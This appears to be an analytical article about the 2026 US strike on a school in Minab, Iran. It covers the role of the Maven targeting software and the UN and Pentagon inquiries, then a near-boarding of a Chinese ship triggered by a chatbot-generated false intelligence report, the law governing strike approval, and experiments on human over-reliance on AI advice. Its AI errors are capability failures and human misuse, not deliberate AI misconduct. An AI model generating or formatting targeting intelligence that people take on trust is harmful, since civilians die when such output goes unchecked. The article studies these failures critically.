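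Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff decide what to hit first, how much fuel a mission needs and which munitions to use. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is embedded in Maven. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

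US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. AI may not have picked them all, because "suggested" could mean several things. The United States had spent decades compiling a list of possible targets in the region, as Albergotti explains. Software that chose 1,000 sites from such a list and put them in order would have suggested 1,000 targets without discovering any. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to the New Indian Express.

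### How a school became a target

One of the places US forces hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so the order of events below comes from news reports, many of which rely on anonymous officials' descriptions of the inquiry.

1. Years before the war, US intelligence recorded the site as a military facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. This was once correct, because the land had belonged to a naval compound.

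2. The school opened in 2016, according to the UN fact-finding mission that later investigated the strike. Commercial satellite images show that workers had finished building walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

3. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them. The tool that held the note had no connection to the database that US forces use to develop targets. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

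4. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

5. Before the war, staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification. According to people involved in the Pentagon inquiry, it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

6. The target went through further reviews. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and says that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Nobody from Centcom's civilian harm team reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced that team from ten people to one, and commanders had also chosen not to involve it.

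7. Someone approved the strike, and two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Public reports don't identify the approver or say what was on that person's screen.

*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the UN mission found that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This doesn't fit easily with the officials' account, in which the old classification put the school on the target list. Both could be true if the intelligence about a commander made an existing target seem more urgent, but nobody has publicly confirmed that.

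There is also no final count of the dead. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* attributes a similar total, including about 120 schoolchildren, to Iranian officials. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. It also says the UN mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. An early report, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), gives 168 students and 14 teachers, possibly listing the total number of deaths as the number of students.

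### Would a calmer reviewer have noticed?

The planners were under time pressure. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over three twelve-hour days would have had about two minutes for each, but many people shared the work, and no public report gives the time anyone spent on the school.

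But most of the mistakes happened when nobody was in a hurry. The 2019 analyst apparently had enough time to look carefully, and noticed the changes. The note didn't protect the children because two computer systems weren't connected, so it never reached the people who needed it. The database then stayed wrong for years of peacetime, including through at least some of the reviews. Reducing the planners' stress in February 2026 would not have fixed the missing connection.

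Being calm would probably have made little difference to the person who gave the final approval. She would have received a target that was listed as military in the database and that several groups of specialists had already passed. Their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed if they all relied on the same record. If she had suspected this, she could have asked whether anyone had looked at a recent photograph, but nothing in the target's file would have prompted her to.

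An imagery specialist might have had a much better chance of recognizing the school. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images US forces used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and after the 2018 image that shows the playground, so they might also have shown signs of a school. They may have been less detailed than the commercial images, or the specialists may have glanced at them and seen the base they expected. If the specialists only glanced, more time and a direct instruction to look for civilian use could have saved the school, even without a new source.

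Albergotti writes that people normally review a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice anything odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Relying on people to request the comparison is a weakness, because it is most useful when they haven't noticed anything odd. The Decoder describes another optional step, called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a new campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether Centcom used it.

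The civilian harm team might have found the school without first doubting the military record, because such a team maps the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Another reviewer who starts from the target's file lacks that advantage. The officials who described the inquiry weren't sure the team would have been enough, though, and a single remaining member could not have studied 1,000 sites in a few days.

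### Did humans or AI make the mistake?

Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, when many people were blaming AI. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. He argues that software probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

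The later account from the Pentagon inquiry gives AI a larger role. Officials said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven, and in particular expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

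These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People labeled the building as military and failed to correct the label, and the software then helped turn the old database entry into a target for the first day. Albergotti may be right that an AI system could have found the school, but the one in use evidently didn't. If Maven had no function for spotting outdated records, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the building was military, because Maven would have given no warning whether it was a school or a missile depot. Staff could easily have been reassured anyway.

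The Centcom staff seem to have believed that Maven had done a check that nobody had asked it to do. This differs from the error in the drone experiment, where volunteers accepted a robot's false identification. Telling the staff how accurate Maven was would not have corrected their belief. They needed to know which checks it performed and which they had to do themselves.

The public record is not enough to determine whether the school would have survived without Maven. A slower process might have reached the site on the third day instead of the first, and someone might have checked it before then. But the wrong label was already in the database, and human planners with paper lists could have chosen the same building.

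### The UN mission and the Pentagon inquiry

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, whose experts the UN Human Rights Council appointed, reported on the strike in September 2026. According to The Times of Israel, the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than the proof a criminal court requires.

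The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. It inferred from the repeated hits that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report*, an article for Antiwar.com, that the mission concluded the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". This wording could mislead readers, because a force can aim at a building without knowing that it's a school. The mission accused the United States of recklessness, holding that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead, although murals, signs and play areas made the school recognisable.

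This seems to contradict the Pentagon officials, who said that confidence in the military label stayed high. People who feel sure that a building is military aren't aware of a substantial risk that it isn't. The two findings could both be true if they concern different people. The Decoder reports that the US Government Accountability Office had flagged long-standing problems with the target database in 2020, and that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Senior officials could therefore have known that some labels were probably wrong, while the staff who handled this target had no particular doubt about its label.

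Because the United States didn't respond to the mission's requests, the mission had no inside account of who knew what. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report. The mission and the unnamed Pentagon officials agree that outdated information and poor verification led to the strike, though this doesn't settle what the law requires of individual approvers.

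The Pentagon's inquiry could resolve much of this. A preliminary review concluded by early March that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike, and Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, says that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing. The House and Senate have each drafted provisions to force the report's release.

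ARY News reported in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the outlet seems to have mistaken the preliminary finding for an official admission. Months later, the United States still had not publicly accepted responsibility.

### What changed after the strike

The most specific change is to the Maven software. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but there is no public figure for how many they caught or missed.

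How well this would have worked at Minab depends on what the new functions can search. If they compare entries within the database, they could find a site with two contradictory labels, but the school had only one label, which was wrong. To find the 2019 note, they would need access to the separate tool that held it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic cross-checks against public services such as Google Maps. The idea is promising because the maps come from outside the military's records. It also shows that separate software can give the approver evidence independent of the targeting system.

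The added warnings may also make staff less careful about checking for outdated records that Maven misses. Before the strike, some staff believed Maven would warn them about outdated intelligence, although it was not required to. Now that it does, they have more reason to relax when no warning appears.

Centcom has announced less. Cooper told Congress in 2026 that the command was focusing on reducing civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies. Centcom hasn't publicly said that it has rebuilt its civilian harm team or made the vetting step compulsory. Either change would address what went wrong more directly than a symposium.

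Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, emphasized the role of people. According to The Decoder, he thinks that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs. If he is right, the reviewers at Minab may have had too little experience as well as too little time, and new software will not easily make up for that.

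### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the Iran war, people caught the error before anyone was hurt. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes an intelligence report, circulated in the spring, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship. Four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynet's summary of the CNN story.

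The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

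All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command that supplied the original intelligence commented. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. It's unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official as saying that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

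The planned operation was a boarding rather than a strike, but the commanders were in much the same position as an officer who receives a written report from an analyst in another room. Their report looked like a human judgement because the standard format removed the signs that it came from a chatbot. They could therefore depend on a machine without knowing it, unlike the officer with the building, who knows that her label came from software.

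The pause helped in this case, which is some evidence for giving people more time. But it helped because the officials could find out where the report's central claim had come from. A calm commander who only reread the finished text might have found it just as persuasive the second time. At Minab, tracing the label to its source would have led to an old database entry, and a reviewer would then have needed the 2019 note, a recent photograph or a business directory to discover that the entry was wrong.

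The close call may not have been unusual. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The public reports don't explain why officials looked again when the aircraft were already flying. A rule may have required it, or someone may have felt uneasy about boarding a Chinese ship. An army could write such a rule into its procedures, but it couldn't count on someone feeling uneasy, particularly about a target that seemed as ordinary as one naval building among a thousand.

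## What do law and military policy require of the person who approves a strike?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check their targets. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic duties bind them as customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Governments dispute some of the details.

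### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Under the principle of *distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52), an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. This includes a command post but normally excludes a family home. If there is doubt about a home, school or place of worship, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume it is civilian. Article 50(1) sets the same presumption for people.

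Article 57 requires *precautions* from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from launching an attack that would break the rule on proportionality
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

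*Proportionality* (Article 51(5)(b)) applies even when the target is military. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The officer may therefore have to reject a strike on a command post because a family lives upstairs.

Much of the duty depends on what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer with ninety seconds doesn't have to do a check that takes three hours, but she may be able to get more time. Waiting is probably feasible if the countdown only predicts when the people in the building will leave, and forces could find them again tomorrow. It may not be if they are directing fire at the patrol.

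A shortage of time also doesn't remove the presumption. If the officer has done every check she has time for and still doubts that a house has a military use, she must treat it as a house. The law is less clear about how much doubt this takes. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if "substantial" doubt remains.

The approver doesn't have to do the checking herself, because a headquarters can divide the work among analysts, lawyers and targeting staff. Article 57 covers the people who plan an attack as well as the person who authorises it. At Minab, many people had a duty to verify the school's classification before the target reached the final approver.

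### What would a reasonable commander believe?

Courts judge a commander on what she could have known at the time, even if the strike turns out badly. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Lawyers call this the *reasonable commander* standard.

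An approver can probably meet this standard by accepting a machine's output if she knows that the software did well in fair tests in similar towns, nothing contradicts the output, and no further check is feasible. Accepting it with no idea how often the software is wrong probably falls short.

Good software isn't always enough, because other information may be available. Britain also declared on ratification that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of information "from all sources" reasonably available to them. An officer who looks only at the 0.91 when they could open a patrol report in ten seconds has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

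An earlier case suggests that the law can be lenient towards people who rely on a mistaken target nomination. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building because it believed a Yugoslav arms agency was there, and military databases listed the embassy at the wrong location. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

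The committee's opinion was advice on whether to open a criminal investigation, not a court judgment. A state can also break the law without any individual committing a crime. Still, an approver who relied in good faith on faulty software could reasonably hope for similar treatment. Her position would be weaker if the software had a known fault. A commander who has read that some target records are ten years out of date has less excuse for relying on them than one who hasn't.

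### Can software judge proportionality?

Test results are much less help in judging proportionality than in identifying a command post. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns that decision support systems may displace the judgement that proportionality needs. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in each case, using legal and ethical judgement.
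2. Armed forces already turn parts of this judgement into numbers, such as casualty estimates, blast radii and risk scores.
3. AI produces more of these numbers, much faster, at several stages of the targeting process.
4. Commanders under pressure may come to treat the numbers as the answer.
5. They may then approve attacks that an algorithm seems to justify but the law prohibits.

One of Dorsey's examples is the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. It was meant to settle who should decide, but it could easily influence the decision itself. If the limit is ten and the software predicts eight deaths, a commander may feel that eight is acceptable because it is under the limit. Eight deaths might be proportionate if the target is a launcher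 about to fire on a town, but plainly excessive if it is one radio operator.

One objection is that the law fixes what commanders must do, but not how they must reason. Article 57 does not require a commander to reason by analogy, deliberate for a minimum time or avoid arithmetic. Commanders used casualty tables long before AI. If software predicts civilian deaths more accurately than staff can, a commander who uses it has a better basis for her decision. Dorsey accepts that these tools can improve situational awareness and sometimes help prevent violations.

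This reply works well for the estimate of harm but less well for the comparison, since someone still has to decide whether eight deaths are too many. A commander could decide this in advance, for example by ruling out any strike on a lone radio operator that would endanger a civilian, and software could apply her rule. But if the software's designers chose the trade-off and nobody in the chain of command examined it, no commander has judged whether the harm is excessive.

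The fourth step in Dorsey's argument is the least certain. The experiments on AI advice give some reason to expect commanders to defer to the AI on proportionality, but none measured whether they do.

### What US policy means by "appropriate" judgement

The January 2023 revision of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..."

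The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. US officials have explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must review most weapons of this kind before development and again before use. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

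The directive covers only some decision-support software. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks and ranks possible targets for an operator who chooses which to attack, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. So it applies when a missile's own software highlights a building for the officer, but probably not when a program at headquarters puts the same building on a target list. The Maven Smart System seems to be excluded too, although it may have much more influence over who dies than a missile's software does.

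The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are broader and do cover such programs. They require personnel to use appropriate judgement and care, and to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Neither document defines "appropriate" precisely enough for the officer to know whether ninety seconds and a score are sufficient for approving a strike.

In April 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" (one within a larger command) for autonomous warfare. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* quotes a Human Rights Watch official who said that focusing solely on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. The new command could affect how units train with autonomous weapons and how quickly they adopt them, but creating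 it doesn't by itself change who must approve a strike or what that person must know.

### Congress and a legal minimum

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing's subject was the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to the commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body with no power to write laws. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

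The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, which is one reason to want a statute. A 2023 law requires it only to notify Congress within 30 days of a change. Lawmakers have gone further on nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. The defence act for 2025 later made it US policy to require positive human action when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

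A minimum requirement for ordinary strikes would be harder to write. The Minab strike would have met the rule "a person must approve each target", and the officer would meet it even if she pressed the button without looking. "The approver must understand the basis for the strike" is more demanding, but doesn't specify how much she must understand. A law could require someone to compare each target with a source that the software doesn't control, and investigators could check the records for this afterwards. The law would need exceptions, because a ship's crew with a missile thirty seconds away would not have time to comply.

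### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting limits on it beforehand. The ministry argued that requiring live supervision could hamper its forces, since a warship facing hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react.

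In 2023, a more cautious House of Lords committee urged the government to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life and to adopt a working definition of such weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition.

The warship example is a good argument for relaxing human approval in missile defence, where the target is an object flying at the ship, possibly at five times the speed of sound, and hesitation could kill the crew. It gives little support for relaxing approval of strikes on buildings, because staff often have days to check those targets.

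NATO's principles for AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, require clear human responsibility and systems that people can appropriately understand. They don't specify who must approve a strike, and each member still applies its own national rules, so two officers from different countries could see the same AI recommendation and have different duties. This matters more now that NATO's operational command has its own version of Maven, which the alliance bought in 2025.

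### The UN talks in Geneva

Most efforts to write a new international rule have gone through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons after three years of work. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. He said it also requires that people can understand how these weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

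States had weakened the text to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

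Governments also disagree about what the surviving words require. At another transcribed UN session, Türkiye said that the references to control and judgement don't create a new legal standard or require constant direct control. Russia thinks each state should choose its own form of control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had raised the underlying question in 2025 by asking whether people might exercise judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target.

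In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution in October calling for negotiations.

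Even a strong treaty might not help the officer. Dorsey notes that the CCW talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* defines these as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A November 2024 draft would have covered a weapon that identified *or* selected its target, but only if it also engaged the target without a person. Neither draft covers software that only recommends a strike.

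Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states not to narrow the definition in the group's draft report. But under a definition of this type, a manufacturer could take a weapon out of scope by adding an "approve" button, even if the person pressing it knows only what the weapon reports.

States also have a broader forum in the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution in December 2024 on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security. That subject includes decision support. So far this has led to discussion but no binding duties.

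### Presence, grounds and time

The table compares what each set of rules requires of the approver. The last row relies on the chair's summary of the experts' report.

| Rule | Must a person be present for each strike? | Must she understand? | Must she have independent grounds? | Does it mention time or stress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Not expressly | Enough to judge the target and the expected harm | Not by name, but someone must do everything feasible to verify | Time, through "feasible" |
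| Reasonable commander | No | She must be reasonably well informed | Only if such information is reasonably available | Both could count among the circumstances |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Operators must understand the controls | No | Limits on how long the weapon may operate |
| British policy of 2022 | No, advance limits may be enough | Yes, "appropriately" | No | Reaction time, as a reason against live supervision |
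| NATO principles of 2021 | No | Yes, "appropriately" | No | No |
| UN experts' report of 2026 | Disputed | Yes, the weapon's use and effects | No | No |

None of these rules limits how much stress an approver may be under. Pressure would mostly help her in court, because the court would ask what a reasonable person could have done in the same circumstances, and people can do less when they are frightened and have only minutes to decide. The law therefore treats pressure more as a possible excuse than as a danger that armies must reduce.

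That excuse may be weaker if the army created the pressure itself. Suppose a commander sends the officer eighty target nominations in a shift, although nothing about the enemy's behaviour requires that pace. She may truthfully say that she had no time to verify them. The commander would find it harder to use the same excuse, because Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks, and sending her twenty was feasible.

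## How can a person keep an independent judgement in the targeting process?

Article 57 requires commanders to verify targets but does not specify how. An approver can verify a target only if she has time, evidence and the freedom to disagree with the software. Several writers have proposed ways to provide these, and researchers have tested a few, mostly on civilians doing much easier tasks.

### Extended meaningful human control

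Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, think that the demand for meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, should also cover decision support. They set out two conditions. The first comes from a 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross and concerns autonomous weapons: people must be able to assess whether the weapon will attack only legitimate military targets, and to intervene if necessary. The second condition is their extension to decision support. People must be able to:

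- assess whether the system has perceived things correctly
- form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice.

The second condition matters mainly because the person is supposed to catch the system's errors. The officer who sees only a roof and a score, and has ninety seconds to decide, can't do this, even though no strike goes ahead without her signature.

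Amoroso and colleagues propose three ways to meet the condition. Designers should fit displays and procedures to human limits, for instance by slowing people down at high-stakes decisions. Armies should define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach people to question the system as well as operate it. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty to require all three measures or, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals to do so.

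This standard is better than requiring only that a human be present, but an army could meet it with an officer who is able to check every target and never does. The measures below are more specific, and for most of them an inspector could find out whether an army had adopted them.

### Evidence that the software didn't select

A second source can reveal errors that don't show up in the software's own data, because the two sources are less likely to be wrong in the same way. But a person has to choose what to look for. If the software searches an archive and displays only the two intercepts that best match its label, both may be genuine, but the officer won't see the forty that don't match.

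No experiment cited here has measured how much this helps in targeting. The evidence comes from actual errors, such as the one at Minab, where a business directory listed the school.

Checking a target with a phone call takes minutes, while sending a patrol can take hours and may alert the people in the building. If an analyst spends half an hour on each target, twenty targets take ten hours.

If the analyst has already read the software's output, the second source isn't separate from it. A missing directory entry is also weak evidence that a building is military, because directories may list few of the businesses in a poor district.

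### Deciding before the label appears

If the officer writes down what she thinks the building is before she sees the label, she can compare the two, and any disagreement gives her a reason to look again. She may also avoid *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first suggestion they meet. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, people read background information and estimated a quantity. On average, those who saw a suggested figure before reading the background moved about half of the way from that figure to the true value, while those who saw it afterwards moved about two-thirds of the way.

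Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for measures that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures online with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion, depending on the design.

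When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forcing designs. They answered 8% of those questions correctly in the ordinary designs and 27% in the forcing designs, while people with no AI answered 49% correctly. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two types of design, at 56% and 57%, so the forcing designs probably also led people to reject more good advice.

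That could be a good trade-off in targeting, where a wrong strike is usually worse than a missed target. But the figures combine all three forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so the experiment doesn't establish that deciding first works by itself. Participants tended to dislike the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) isolated the effect of deciding before consulting AI. They gave 130 people two puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. People without AI got 33% right, and people who could use ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group, who could try each puzzle alone before getting ChatGPT, got 67%. This third group also used ChatGPT about twice as much as the second. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment suggests that deciding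 first makes people use good advice more, but it doesn't test whether they would catch bad advice. Using the chatbot more would be a drawback if its answers were wrong.

Even experts can abandon a sound judgement when an AI contradicts it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI generally made them more accurate, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. They gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more, while those with more experience relied on it less. The participants may have forgotten their first estimates by the second session, so an officer who has just written down her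 own judgement might be more likely to keep to it.

The least encouraging result comes from a task more like the officer's, judging how dangerous someone is from ambiguous evidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that such measures can even worsen automation bias.

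A further difficulty in targeting is that the officer knows the software nominated the building, because it is on her screen. An army could hide which buildings were nominated by mixing them with ordinary ones from the same streets and asking its analysts what each building is. With equal numbers of both, this would double the analysts' work, but it would also show how often they mistake an ordinary building for a military one.

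The first answer should also allow for "can't tell". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to give a judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Offering money for correct answers raised that 1% to only 7%. If an officer records that she can't tell what a roof is for before she sees a confident label, she at least preserves a doubt that the label could have replaced.

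If there is no time for a separate first answer, the software could describe what it has found without making a recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. They chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended an answer, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case. The officer's display could similarly read "vehicles with antennas outside on three days" instead of "command post". This takes her no extra time, but it works only if the software can identify the features behind its label, and she still sees only the features it picked out.

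### Showing how old the data is and where it came from

If each piece of information came with its date and a record of its origin, the officer could see that an image is seven years old, or that three reports all repeat one database entry. Both are quick to read, which matters because people tend not to make the effort to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations of an AI's advice reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

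More information about a system doesn't always help the person using it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid recommended turning left or right, or staying on course, and half of the students also saw a display of its confidence. Those students followed its turn recommendations 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. The display made no significant difference to their safety or their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, students who saw its confidence followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

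The confidence figures may not have been informative enough. On the hardest problems, the aid displayed 65–69% confidence but was right only about 59% of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75–80% and was always right, so a small difference in displayed confidence reflected a large difference in accuracy. Students in both groups still followed the aid less on hard problems, probably because they had seen it fail there.

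In an earlier experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that the aid accounted for the navigation rules they had just learned. The students followed its correct advice to break one of those rules 61% of the time, compared with 48% in a previous study without that explanation. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made them safer. Either way, an explanation can persuade people to follow advice without getting them to check it.

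These results concern estimates of the software's accuracy, so they aren't direct evidence against showing an image's age. But they suggest that a small grey date in the corner won't change much. A stronger safeguard would block a strike until someone obtained a recent image or signed a statement explaining why the old one was good enough.

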